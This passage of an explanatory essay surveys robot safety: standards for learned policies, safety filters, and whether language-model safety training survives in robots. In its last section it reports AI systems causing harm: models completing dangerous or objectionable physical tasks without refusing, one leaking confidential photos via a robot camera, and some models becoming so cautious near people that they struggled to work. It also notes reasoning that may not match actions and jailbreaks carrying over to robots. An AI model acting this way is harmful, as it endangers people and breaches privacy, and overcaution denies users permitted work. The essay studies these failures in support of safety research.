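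ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports an 18-month schedule for the standard, so it is unlikely to appear before the middle of 2028. Several manufacturers, including Unitree and UBTech, are taking part in the work. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official expects more than 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. If production continues at that rate, Chinese factories will have made well over 100,000 more before the standard is finished.

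Some manufacturers would rather not have binding rules. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards. Franklin argues that companies must still comply with voluntary standards once their customers or regulators demand certification.

### Certifying a learned policy

More staff and money could reduce delay. A more serious objection is that functional safety standards were written for controllers whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. For example, if a gate opens, the arm must stop within a set time. An engineer can trace that requirement to specific lines of code and relays, and check each one.

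A learned policy's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that are adjusted together in training. It has no line of code for stopping, and nobody can identify which numbers keep the arm away from a person. Many policies also begin each movement from random numbers, so the same scene can lead to different motions. Perlo and colleagues argue that current robot regulations are ill-suited to highly autonomous systems, and that robots that keep learning after release are especially hard to test and assure.

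Testing can't easily replace analysis. A common requirement for protective functions on industrial robots is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about 3 million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for one robot running continuously. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but the company would in principle have to repeat the test for each new version of the robots' control policy. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the test.

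Hazard analysis has a similar difficulty with generalist robots. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to establish where a humanoid will work, what it will do and which people it will encounter before choosing which standard to apply. A factory operator can answer those questions more easily than the owner of a generalist robot can.

Defenders of product standards can reasonably argue that keeping the learned policy out of the protective functions deals with many hazards. If a conventional controller caps the arm's speed at 0.63 m/s, a free collision with the chest stays within the force limit whatever the policy does. An inspector can then certify the cap without evaluating the policy. This doesn't help with semantic hazards such as the peanuts, and it is harder to apply to humanoids. When cutting the power makes a robot fall, the controller that keeps it upright becomes part of the protection,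 and developers often train that controller too.

Standards bodies have begun to deal with learned components directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, separates AI components that carry out a safety function from those that can affect safety only indirectly or not at all. It also sorts them by how well existing methods can assure them. Some are simple enough for the existing functional safety standards, others need additional methods, and for the rest no known set of methods is sufficient. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety engineering to the data and training behind AI.

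Standards work for humanoids has started with data. DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets* describes a project that began in January 2026 to write general requirements for the datasets used for these robots. Franklin expects the group responsible to discuss what data a safe and reliable humanoid needs. Such a standard could require recordings of failures as well as successes. Sinha and colleagues found that most training data lacks failures. But good data doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so an inspector would still need a way to judge the trained policy.

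The Machinery Regulation makes that need more pressing. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and whose behaviour can change. The assessor will have to decide what evidence is enough, although experts have not yet agreed on how to certify a policy as complex as a VLA. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, with industry-led standards filling the gap until legislation arrives. Both proposals depend on tests that can predict how a robot will behave in places where nobody has tested it.

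Standards committees can choose among methods, but they usually rely on others to develop them. The contact limits exist because accident insurers, who pay when workers are hurt, paid researchers to press probes and swing pendulums into volunteers. Nobody has yet done the equivalent work for learned policies, and it is likely to be much harder. The product view is therefore a stronger argument against a new kind of law or institution than against dedicated safety research.

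## Whether safety can be a separate part of the robot

A controller that caps an arm's speed is a simple example of a separate safety part. Control engineers have tried to build something much more general. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes safety filters as an increasingly popular way to keep an autonomous system safe under any policy. If one filter could do this for every hazard, its builders would not need to understand the policy. One group of researchers could make robots more capable while another made them safe, and the two groups would only have to agree on how to connect their parts.

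### How a safety filter works

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor checks whether the proposed action would keep the robot safe. The fallback policy can keep the robot safe once it takes over. The intervention rule determines what happens when an action fails the check. The simplest rule switches to the fallback at the last moment, which leaves the main policy as free as possible but can make the robot jerk back and forth at the safety limit. A smoother rule changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

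Filters based on control barrier functions use the smoother rule. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from an equation for how the robot moves:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the robot's state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, x' is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the command to the motors. The term f(x) describes how the state would change without any command, and g(x) describes how much the command affects that change.

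The engineer then chooses a function h(x) that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive everywhere else. The states where h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set, and the robot must never leave it. One way to ensure this would be to forbid h from ever decreasing, but then a robot across the room from a person could never come any closer. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions, it is enough to forbid a decrease at the edge of the safe set. A robot following only that rule could move at full speed until it reached the edge. The control barrier condition is a compromise:

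h' ≥ −αh(x)

Here h' is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer picks. The value of h is large far from danger, so it can fall quickly there. It can fall only slowly near the edge, and it cannot fall at all at the edge itself. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative.

Finally, the filter solves a small optimisation problem each time the policy proposes a command:

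choose u to minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to h' ≥ −αh(x)

The filter picks the permitted command nearest to the proposed one. A computer can do this many times a second because h' depends linearly on u. The calculation doesn't depend on where the proposed command came from, so the same filter works for a person with a joystick, a hand-written program or a VLA.

### A robot approaching a person

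Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. Let d be the distance between them, so that h = d − 0.5, and let α be 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed u while the person approaches at speed w, the distance shrinks at u + w, so h' = −(u + w). (In the general equation, the state is d, f is −w and g is −1.) The barrier condition then becomes:

u ≤ (d − 0.5) − w

| Distance | Person's speed towards the robot | Highest permitted speed towards the person |
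|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.6 m/s | −0.1 m/s |

The negative speed in the last row means the robot must back off at 0.1 m/s or faster. If the policy proposes moving at 1 m/s towards a person who is standing still, the filter allows this at 2 m but slows the robot to 0.5 m/s at 1 m. A robot that started 2 m away and always moved at the limit would be about 0.57 m away after three seconds. It would then keep moving closer, more and more slowly, without ever reaching 0.5 m.

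This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. But following the limit from 2 m means slowing down at 1.5 m/s² at first, and a heavy robot might manage only 1 m/s². Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other main method that Wang and colleagues cover, can take such limits into account. For every state, it calculates how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s² needs 1.125 m to stop. If the person is 1.6 m away, braking can no longer keep the robot 0.5 m clear, even though it is still outside that distance.

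According to Wang and colleagues, reachability comes closest to finding the largest safe set, but the exact numerical method suits only robots that can be described with a few numbers. Their example, a car on a track, needs five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. A grid with 50 values for each has about 312 million points, and a sixth number would multiply that by 50. Barrier functions need very little computation, but somebody has to find a suitable h, which is harder when the motors have limits. For more complicated robots, researchers train neural networks to approximate either method.

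Barrier functions are already used outside the laboratory. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using them on an F-16 test jet, and one of its authors runs 3Laws, a company that turns such filters into products for robots. Safety can therefore be a separate part of the machine, and even a separate business, for hazards that an engineer can describe with positions and speeds.

### What the guarantee depends on

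The filter keeps the *measured* distance above 0.5 m. Suppose the robot's sensors can be wrong by up to 0.3 m. If they overestimate by that much, a person 2 m away appears to be 2.3 m away, and the filter permits 1.8 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. More importantly, the robot can keep approaching until the real distance is almost 0.2 m, so the filter guarantees only 0.2 m of separation instead of 0.5 m.

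Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a robot out of the safe set, and that the barrier condition then drives it back. For example, at a correctly measured 0.4 m, h is −0.1 and the robot must retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster. The barrier condition doesn't help if the robot steadily overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, because it then measures 0.7 m and the filter lets it approach at up to 0.2 m/s.

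An engineer can restore the original guarantee by adding the error to the margin, so that h = d − 0.8. But if the sensors underestimate by 0.3 m, the robot will stop about 1.1 m from the person, which is too far away to hand over a cup. The larger margin also works only if the engineer can bound the error, and no such bound exists for a camera system that fails to detect the person at all.

The guarantee also requires that a permitted action always exists. In the example, someone who keeps walking at 1.6 m/s forces the robot to retreat faster and faster, up to 1.6 m/s at the edge of the safe set. If the robot can reverse at only 0.5 m/s, it has no permitted action once the person is closer than 1.6 m. People on both sides of the robot can cause the same problem. Suppose a child 0.8 m in front of the robot walks towards it at 0.5 m/s while an adult stands 0.6 m behind it. The robot must back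 up at 0.2 m/s or faster to stay clear of the child, but at no more than 0.1 m/s to stay clear of the adult. The filter then has no solution, so the engineer must decide beforehand which rule to relax.

### Light arms and padding

Some protection doesn't depend on sensors at all. A light arm carries less energy at a given speed, and soft material spreads a collision over a longer time. The spring model behind the contact-force limits shows how much this can matter. Rearranged, its formula gives a peak force of v√(μk), so the force falls when either the reduced mass μ or the stiffness k does. The table gives the force on a chest (40 kg, 25,000 N/m) at 1 m/s, with and without padding of 5,000 N/m:

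| Effective mass of the arm | Bare | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 447 N | 183 N |
| 2 kg | 218 N | 89 N |

Together, reducing the mass and adding padding cut the force by four-fifths. The padded 2 kg arm would stay below even the stricter 110 N limit that Behrens and Pliske measured for the breastbone. But padding takes up room, because it has to compress by nearly 4 cm on the heavier arm.

These measures work whichever policy is running, even if every camera fails. Feng and colleagues call the layer containing a robot's sensors and motors the last line of defence against physical harm. But the force still rises in proportion to speed, so a firm limit also requires motors that can't move the arm too fast. Light and weak robots can also do less: an arm too weak to injure anyone is probably too weak to help a person out of bed. And padding on the arm doesn't protect people from a knife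 the robot is holding.

Hardware can provide basic protection that software updates can't remove. Feng and colleagues want designers to combine it with software that checks both the meaning of an action and its physical feasibility, because a robot with a soft arm can still hand peanuts to someone who is allergic to them.

### Hazards without a formula

Sinha and colleagues point out that a person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, which react to produce toxic gas. It's hard to write an h(x) for this because the robot makes the same movements whether it pours bleach into a bucket of water or a bucket of ammonia. The engineer would have to add the bucket's contents to the state, give the robot a way to determine them, and do the same for every other dangerous mixture.

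When a robot handles a hot pan near a child, the distance that matters is between the pan and the child. To use that distance, the software must first establish that the pan is hot and that the person nearby is a child who is likely to grab it. A rule that keeps the robot away from the child would not prevent an accident if the robot left the pan with its handle over the edge of the stove. The child could pull it down ten minutes later, when the robot is in another room.

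The fallback is also less obvious. The wheeled robot could usually stop or back away, but stopping isn't safe for a robot carrying the pan. It has to find a heat-resistant surface out of the child's reach, so a filter for such hazards needs a fallback policy that can do this.

### Letting a language model write the rules

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the barrier function but uses a language model to determine what it should protect. The software first combines 50 to 200 colour and depth images into a three-dimensional map of the objects in a scene. GPT-4o is then used to identify, for each object, where the thing in the robot's gripper must not go. For a cup of water, one such place is "above the laptop". The software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result. Inside that surface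 h is negative, so an ordinary filter can keep the gripper out.

GPT-4o also determines whether the robot should approach an object slowly and whether it may tilt what it is holding. For a slow approach, the software tightens the barrier condition so that h cannot fall as quickly. The optimisation only penalises tilting, so the filter can still allow it.

The researchers moved a real arm by remote control through 40 runs for each type of filter. They measured how much of the time the arm broke at least one rule:

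| Scene and held object | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but did almost nothing about the candle. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

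The zeros show that the robot obeyed the rules it was given, but not that the rules were complete, because a hazard that GPT-4o missed would not have counted as a violation. The researchers separately compared GPT-4o's rules with more than 50 that they had written themselves. When the software prompted GPT-4o about one relationship at a time, GPT-4o found 99% of the researchers' rules, but 40% of the rules it proposed were not on their list. When the software prompted it for everything at once, it found only 78%. Most of the errors were unnecessary rules, which are less serious because they usually just make the robot take a detour, whereas a missing rule can cause a fire. However, the researchers adjusted the wording of their prompts until the answers were accurate enough on this list, so GPT-4o would probably do worse in unfamiliar homes.

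This approach suits hazards that can be drawn as a region of space. It could keep a bottle of bleach away from a bucket if the map recorded that the bucket contained ammonia, but a camera can't easily distinguish ammonia from water. Brunke and colleagues also assumed that nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it, so they didn't test settings such as a kitchen with a toddler in it. They left changing surroundings to future work.

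### Learning to recognise a spill

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do without a hand-written h. They train a world model that compresses each camera image into a latent state, a long list of numbers, and predicts how that list will change after an action. People label images that show a failure, such as spilled sweets, and a classifier learns to give failures a negative score. The method then applies reachability inside the world model. If we leave out randomness in the predictions, the safety value V of a latent state z is:

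V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z')}

Here ℓ(z) is the classifier's score, and z' is the predicted latent state after action a. A situation is therefore only as safe as the worse of how it looks now and how it will turn out if the robot acts as safely as it can. If the predicted value after the policy's next action is too low, a learned safety policy takes over.

In one simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In a 28-step sequence where they fell, the classifier detected the failure only at the end, but V became negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, a red block fell in 36% without the filter and 20% with it, and the robot lifted the green block safely in 64% without the filter and 80% with it.

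The researchers then used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which people deliberately spilled sweets. A policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and in 3 of those it dropped a single sweet. The filter barely interfered with a good policy, and it also corrected a person who was operating the arm by remote control. This is the best evidence here that a separate part can prevent a hazard nobody has written down as a formula, because the researchers did not have to change the filter for either policy or for the person.

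This is much weaker than the guarantee in the distance example. Nakamura and colleagues state that their system has no formal assurance, because errors can enter through the world model, the classifier or the calculation of V. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the kind of bag the world model had learned from.

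Later work has focused on such errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that these filters rely on the world model's standard predictions both in training and in use, so they can fail when the effects of an action are uncertain. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training, as if on a slippery road. Earlier filters let it hit an obstacle. One of them compared the predictions of several models and treated disagreement as a warning, but the predictions still agreed when they were all wrong.

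Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When the errors grow, their filter allows for a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them, so it steered the car away in time. If a new run resembles the ones used for calibration, they can prove a limit on how often the prediction error will exceed the allowance, but this doesn't prove that the car won't crash. The method is most cautious at the start, when it has little data, but it needs data on some errors before it can adapt, so it should work better on a slippery road than with a bottle that breaks the first time the robot squeezes it.

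### Whether the guardrail must be a generalist

A filter for one kind of bag isn't much use in a home, where a guardrail may have to be the "safety generalist" that Sinha and colleagues describe.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried to build a more general filter. Theirs accepts a rule in ordinary language, such as "avoid the milk box", and uses the vision-language part of an existing robot policy to relate the rule to the scene. They tested it on 50 simulated scenes per task, once with camera images and once with the exact positions of the objects:

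| Task | Filter | Task success | Runs with a forbidden collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | None | 100% | 76% |
| Moving a block | Exact positions | 60% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Cameras | 40% | 46% |
| Wiping a table | None | 62% | 84% |
| Wiping a table | Exact positions | 9% | 48% |
| Wiping a table | Cameras | 6% | 72% |

The filter prevented some collisions, but it also prevented a great deal of useful work. Even with exact positions, collisions remained well above zero, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem. The filter responded to the wording of the rule. In a separate test of moving a block, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With two objects that the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

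These rules only specified what the robot should avoid or which block it should pick up next, and the training used distances from the simulator to define a failure. A true generalist would have to recognise failures by itself. Tabbara and colleagues therefore showed eleven vision-language models 250 images of broken rules and 250 images without a violation. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate, but it detected only 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% but also raised a false alarm on 64% of the safe images. Newer models may do better, but a guardrail that misses nearly half the failures can't support a safety case by itself.

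Reusing part of the policy is an easy way to give a filter broad knowledge, but the filter may also miss what the policy misses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a similar risk in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball around a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's world model left it out of its latent states, which were practically the same for both scenes. A filter that works from those latent states has to accept the push in both scenes or refuse it in both, however good its classifier is.

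They compared three filters, adjusting each to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions:

| What the filter works from | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent states | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent states from a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Its own, trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

When the filter had its own view of the scene, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. But the ball hit a wall in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less with the other two filters, probably because those filters so often stopped the ball altogether. The test used one small maze, and a model trained on the whole internet may retain much more than this planner did. Still, the result is evidence for a separate safety part with its own perception as well as its own rules.

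The experiment also shows a weakness in the promise that a filter can handle any policy. The barrier condition in the distance example holds for every command a policy could propose, but the 2% figure is an estimate based on random pushes, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the actions a planner chooses. A policy that often proposes the kinds of hazard the filter misjudges could cause many more accidents than the figure suggests. Developers would therefore have to test a learned filter together with the policy it guards, and probably again after each major update.

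Sinha and colleagues seem to be right that a guardrail for a generalist robot needs broad understanding, but it doesn't need every skill the policy has. A filter can detect that a pan is about to tip without being able to cook. Some of its mistakes also matter less than a policy's, since refusing a safe action usually only causes a delay. The fallback is more demanding, because putting down a hot pan safely takes some of the skill needed to cook with it.

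A safety team could therefore build a guardrail without knowing how the policy works internally, as Nakamura and colleagues did. It could work on collisions largely alone, using equations and sensors whose errors it can measure. For hazards involving spills, poisons or children, it would need recordings of failures, a good world model and a vision-language model that recognises danger. Capability teams are already building most of these, so a separate safety part would depend heavily on their work.

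## Whether safety research on language models carries over to robots

A team that builds a guardrail from somebody else's vision-language model needs to know how much of that model's safety training will still work on a robot. Chatbot companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many robot models start from the same kind of model. A separate field of robot safety has less to do if this training still works on robots. Even if it doesn't, robot developers might be able to repeat it using the methods that worked for chatbots.

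### Why it might carry over and why it might not

The main reason for optimism is that a VLA usually begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from text and images that knives cut and that toddlers put things in their mouths. Nobody has to demonstrate each of these facts to the robot. The planner above a VLA also resembles a chatbot, because it reads instructions and writes text. Google's current planner builds on the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that the planner complies with Gemini's policies on harmful content about as well as the original model does, so the extra training for robotics did not erase the earlier safety training. But those policies cover what a model writes, and the result may not hold for a model that produces movements.

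Chatbot developers train a model to write a refusal instead of a harmful answer, but a model that controls a robot by outputting joint positions can't write one. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on robot demonstrations could also make it less likely to refuse, since the robot does what it was told in most demonstrations. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, some researchers have begun to add a round of training on human preferences, as chatbot developers do.

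Robots are also harder to oversee, because people can read a chatbot's answers but learn little from a list of joint positions. A robot can write out its reasoning before it moves, as the model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* does, but Sinha and colleagues warn that its movements may not match that reasoning. For example, it might write that a hot pan should stay away from a child and then carry the pan past the child.

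Weaknesses can also carry over from language models to robots. Li and colleagues point out that attacks first seen in digital systems, such as prompts that get a language model to break its rules, can do far more damage when the model controls a machine.

### What models know about danger

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model accepts English, so a programmer can now put the laws in its prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works.

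The researchers first built ASIMOV, a collection of situations paired with instructions. Some situations come from American hospital reports, which a language model turned into scenes from the injured person's point of view. Others began as ordinary camera images of homes and offices, to which an image generator added a danger such as a small child or a chainsaw. The researchers then asked a model whether each instruction was undesirable and compared its answers with people's votes.

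They also used language models to write constitutions, which are lists of rules for a robot to follow. The software examined a dangerous scene, wrote a rule that would have prevented the harm, and merged many such rules into one list. It then looked for cases in which a rule would give a bad result, and amended the rule. Asimov's First Law, for instance, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the software added the idea of minimising harm. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people:

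| Rules in the prompt | Normal use | Told to treat good as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last column shows results for a simulated compromised model. The researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still obey any constitution it had. Having a constitution made a large difference in this test. In normal use, the best constitution added only about four points, because the model already answered most questions correctly without one. Even that gain may come partly from wording, since the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

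The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, so it is slow for a robot to process and hard for a person to check. Rules can also have unintended results. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on a harder version called ASIMOV-2.0:

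| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scene | 92% correct, averaged over the three models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Point only to objects the robot's body can handle safely | Wrong in 39% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

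In the last task, the model received a picture and a limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per robot arm, and had to point to suitable objects. Scores also fell when the models watched videos instead of reading. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. When asked to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

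The models did worse as the tasks came closer to controlling a robot. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores alone can't show why. Smaller models, which are easier to run on board a robot, generally scored lower than large ones. Methods from language-model research reduced some of these failings. Jindal and colleagues improved the results by giving models more time to reason. They also trained models on worked examples of reasoning about a robot's limits, and those models outperformed all the others they tested.

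Current models probably know more than earlier ones. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google's July 2026 planner follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other frontier models. Google DeepMind still tells customers not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. With the same release, Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to what a robot has to do than answering questions about a hospital report.

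### From the right answer to a safe action

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how often the same model refuses requests on ASIMOV-2.0 when only the form of its output changes. The model refused 45.7% of the time when it answered in words, but only 4.9% of the time when it had to give the coordinates of something in the picture. Robots rely on coordinates to locate what they are about to grasp, so this failure is directly relevant to them.

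The researchers then gave the model safety training that covered coordinates as well as words. Afterward, it refused 68.9% of the time when asked for coordinates, although the training had included nothing from ASIMOV-2.0. The model's earlier refusals had mostly failed to carry over from words to coordinates, but the training method worked when the researchers applied it to coordinates directly.

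Häon and Stocking cite a case from Butter-Bench, a 2025 test of robots controlled by language models, in which Claude used a real robot's camera to photograph confidential material and gave the pictures to the user. They say that the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, and they conclude that its guardrails restrict one form of a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. This single episode is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the model may not have recognised that the material was confidential.

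*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) offers a general explanation. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn which texts to avoid. But whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the model's input may not include that information. The paper concludes that training can't make actions safe, and that something must check each action as the agent tries to carry it out.

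This seems right for some robot hazards and too strong for others. A robot can't see from a kitchen that a guest is allergic to peanuts, so training wouldn't help unless someone had told it about the allergy. But a robot can see that it is about to put a phone in a bowl of water, and training could teach it to stop.

Recent general-purpose models allow a stronger test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control a robot arm by writing and running code, although nobody trained it to handle objects with a robot. If it behaves unsafely, fine-tuning on robot data can't be the cause. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave GPT-6 Astra and two related models control of a simulated arm. In some tasks, an innocent request was dangerous because of something in the scene, such as an empty pot on the cooker that the user wanted switched on. In others, the user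 openly asked for something objectionable. The table shows how often the task ended in an unsafe outcome:

| Model | Innocent request, dangerous scene | Openly objectionable request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 76% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 71% |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. Harm was avoided only when the robot tried a task and failed. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, which asked models about safety, more reasoning had improved safety. Here, more reasoning was associated with more unsafe outcomes, apparently because GPT-6 Astra became better at finishing the tasks it started.

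The second column rests on only seven or eight tasks per model, and some of the requests are mild, such as writing profanity on a whiteboard, which a chatbot might also do if asked. Others are more serious, such as drawing a Nazi flag, which GPT-6 Astra did with a real robot arm. Sinha and colleagues cite Hundt and colleagues (2025), who warn that robots driven by language models risk acting out discrimination, violence and crime. The first column is probably the better evidence about accidents. A current chatbot would presumably advise against wiping a power strip with a wet cloth if asked whether it was safe, but nobody asked the models that question in these tests.

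Other tests show more variation between models. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a physical arm. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the user later asks it to put the pan in their hands. It counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual harm. Without extra safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water.

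The low end of that range suggests that some safety carries over, and that the complete lack of refusals in Sun and Zhang's tests may be partly due to their choice of models, tasks or software. Zhu and colleagues also found that some models became so cautious when people were near the physical robot that they struggled to do their work, although they had managed similar scenes in simulation without trouble.

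### What training on robot data does

Fine-tuning poses another problem for robot makers who use VLAs. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a language model can weaken its safety training even when nobody intends it to, and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that also process images. Nobody seems to have published a direct test for robots, which would compare how often a vision-language model refuses dangerous requests before and after it is turned into a VLA.

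The closest available test compares how robots perform on safe and dangerous tasks. Earlier benchmarks such as SafeAgentBench, which places robot agents in simulated household hazards, make it hard to tell caution from clumsiness, because a robot that fails to hand a knife to a baby may simply have dropped it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each hazardous task with a safe one that needs the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a stove and putting it on a tray. A robot that understood the danger would often succeed at the safe task and almost never do the hazardous one.

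Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks. As the VLAs became better at these tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous versions, which they had never practised. The researchers then tested one of them, π0, on a real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction and a soft mannequin in place of the baby:

| Type of task | Safe version completed | Hazardous version completed | Hazardous version after refusal training |
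|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Before refusal training, π0 completed hazardous versions of tasks almost as often as safe ones. The small difference may not reflect caution, because in simulation π0 sometimes failed at a hazardous task only once harm was imminent.

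Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning suppresses or bypasses knowledge of danger that the original vision-language model had. They point out that a vision-language model acting as a judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests, though it missed every hazard to property. But the judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was a separate model. The models inside the four VLAs may have had less of this knowledge before fine-tuning, and may have had little refusal training for fine-tuning to undo.

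The last column of the table is the best evidence that a method from language-model research can work on a VLA. A robot has to refuse through movement, so the researchers generated recordings of refusals. After a hazardous instruction, the arm starts with a harmless action, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. The researchers mixed these recordings with the safe demonstrations in equal numbers. The rate of completed hazards fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on the safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

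However, the VLAs seem to have learned partly from surface patterns. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions looked almost identical, including handing things to a baby. The refusal recordings also seem to have covered the same kinds of hazard as the tests, so the result is little evidence of how the VLAs would handle dangers that nobody thought to include. Alt and colleagues expect covering those dangers to be the hard part, because safety training for robots needs many rare situations and nobody yet knows how to generate enough realistic ones.

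### Reading a robot's model from the inside

If a VLA writes nothing that people can check, researchers may still be able to read its internal activity. Interpretability research aims to do this, but has mostly dealt with language models. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tried it on VLAs and found that concepts from the original vision-language model survived fine-tuning on robot data. These concepts were connected with how the model chose its behaviour as well as how it understood the instruction. Swann and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can try to interpret. They found understandable features in VLAs that they could use to steer the model.

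These results give some support to Chen and colleagues' suspicion. If general concepts survive fine-tuning, concepts of danger may survive too, while having little effect on the robot's movements. Refusal training could then work by connecting existing knowledge to those movements, which would be much easier than teaching a robot about every hazard from scratch. This remains a guess until somebody looks for those concepts in a VLA and measures whether they influence its actions.

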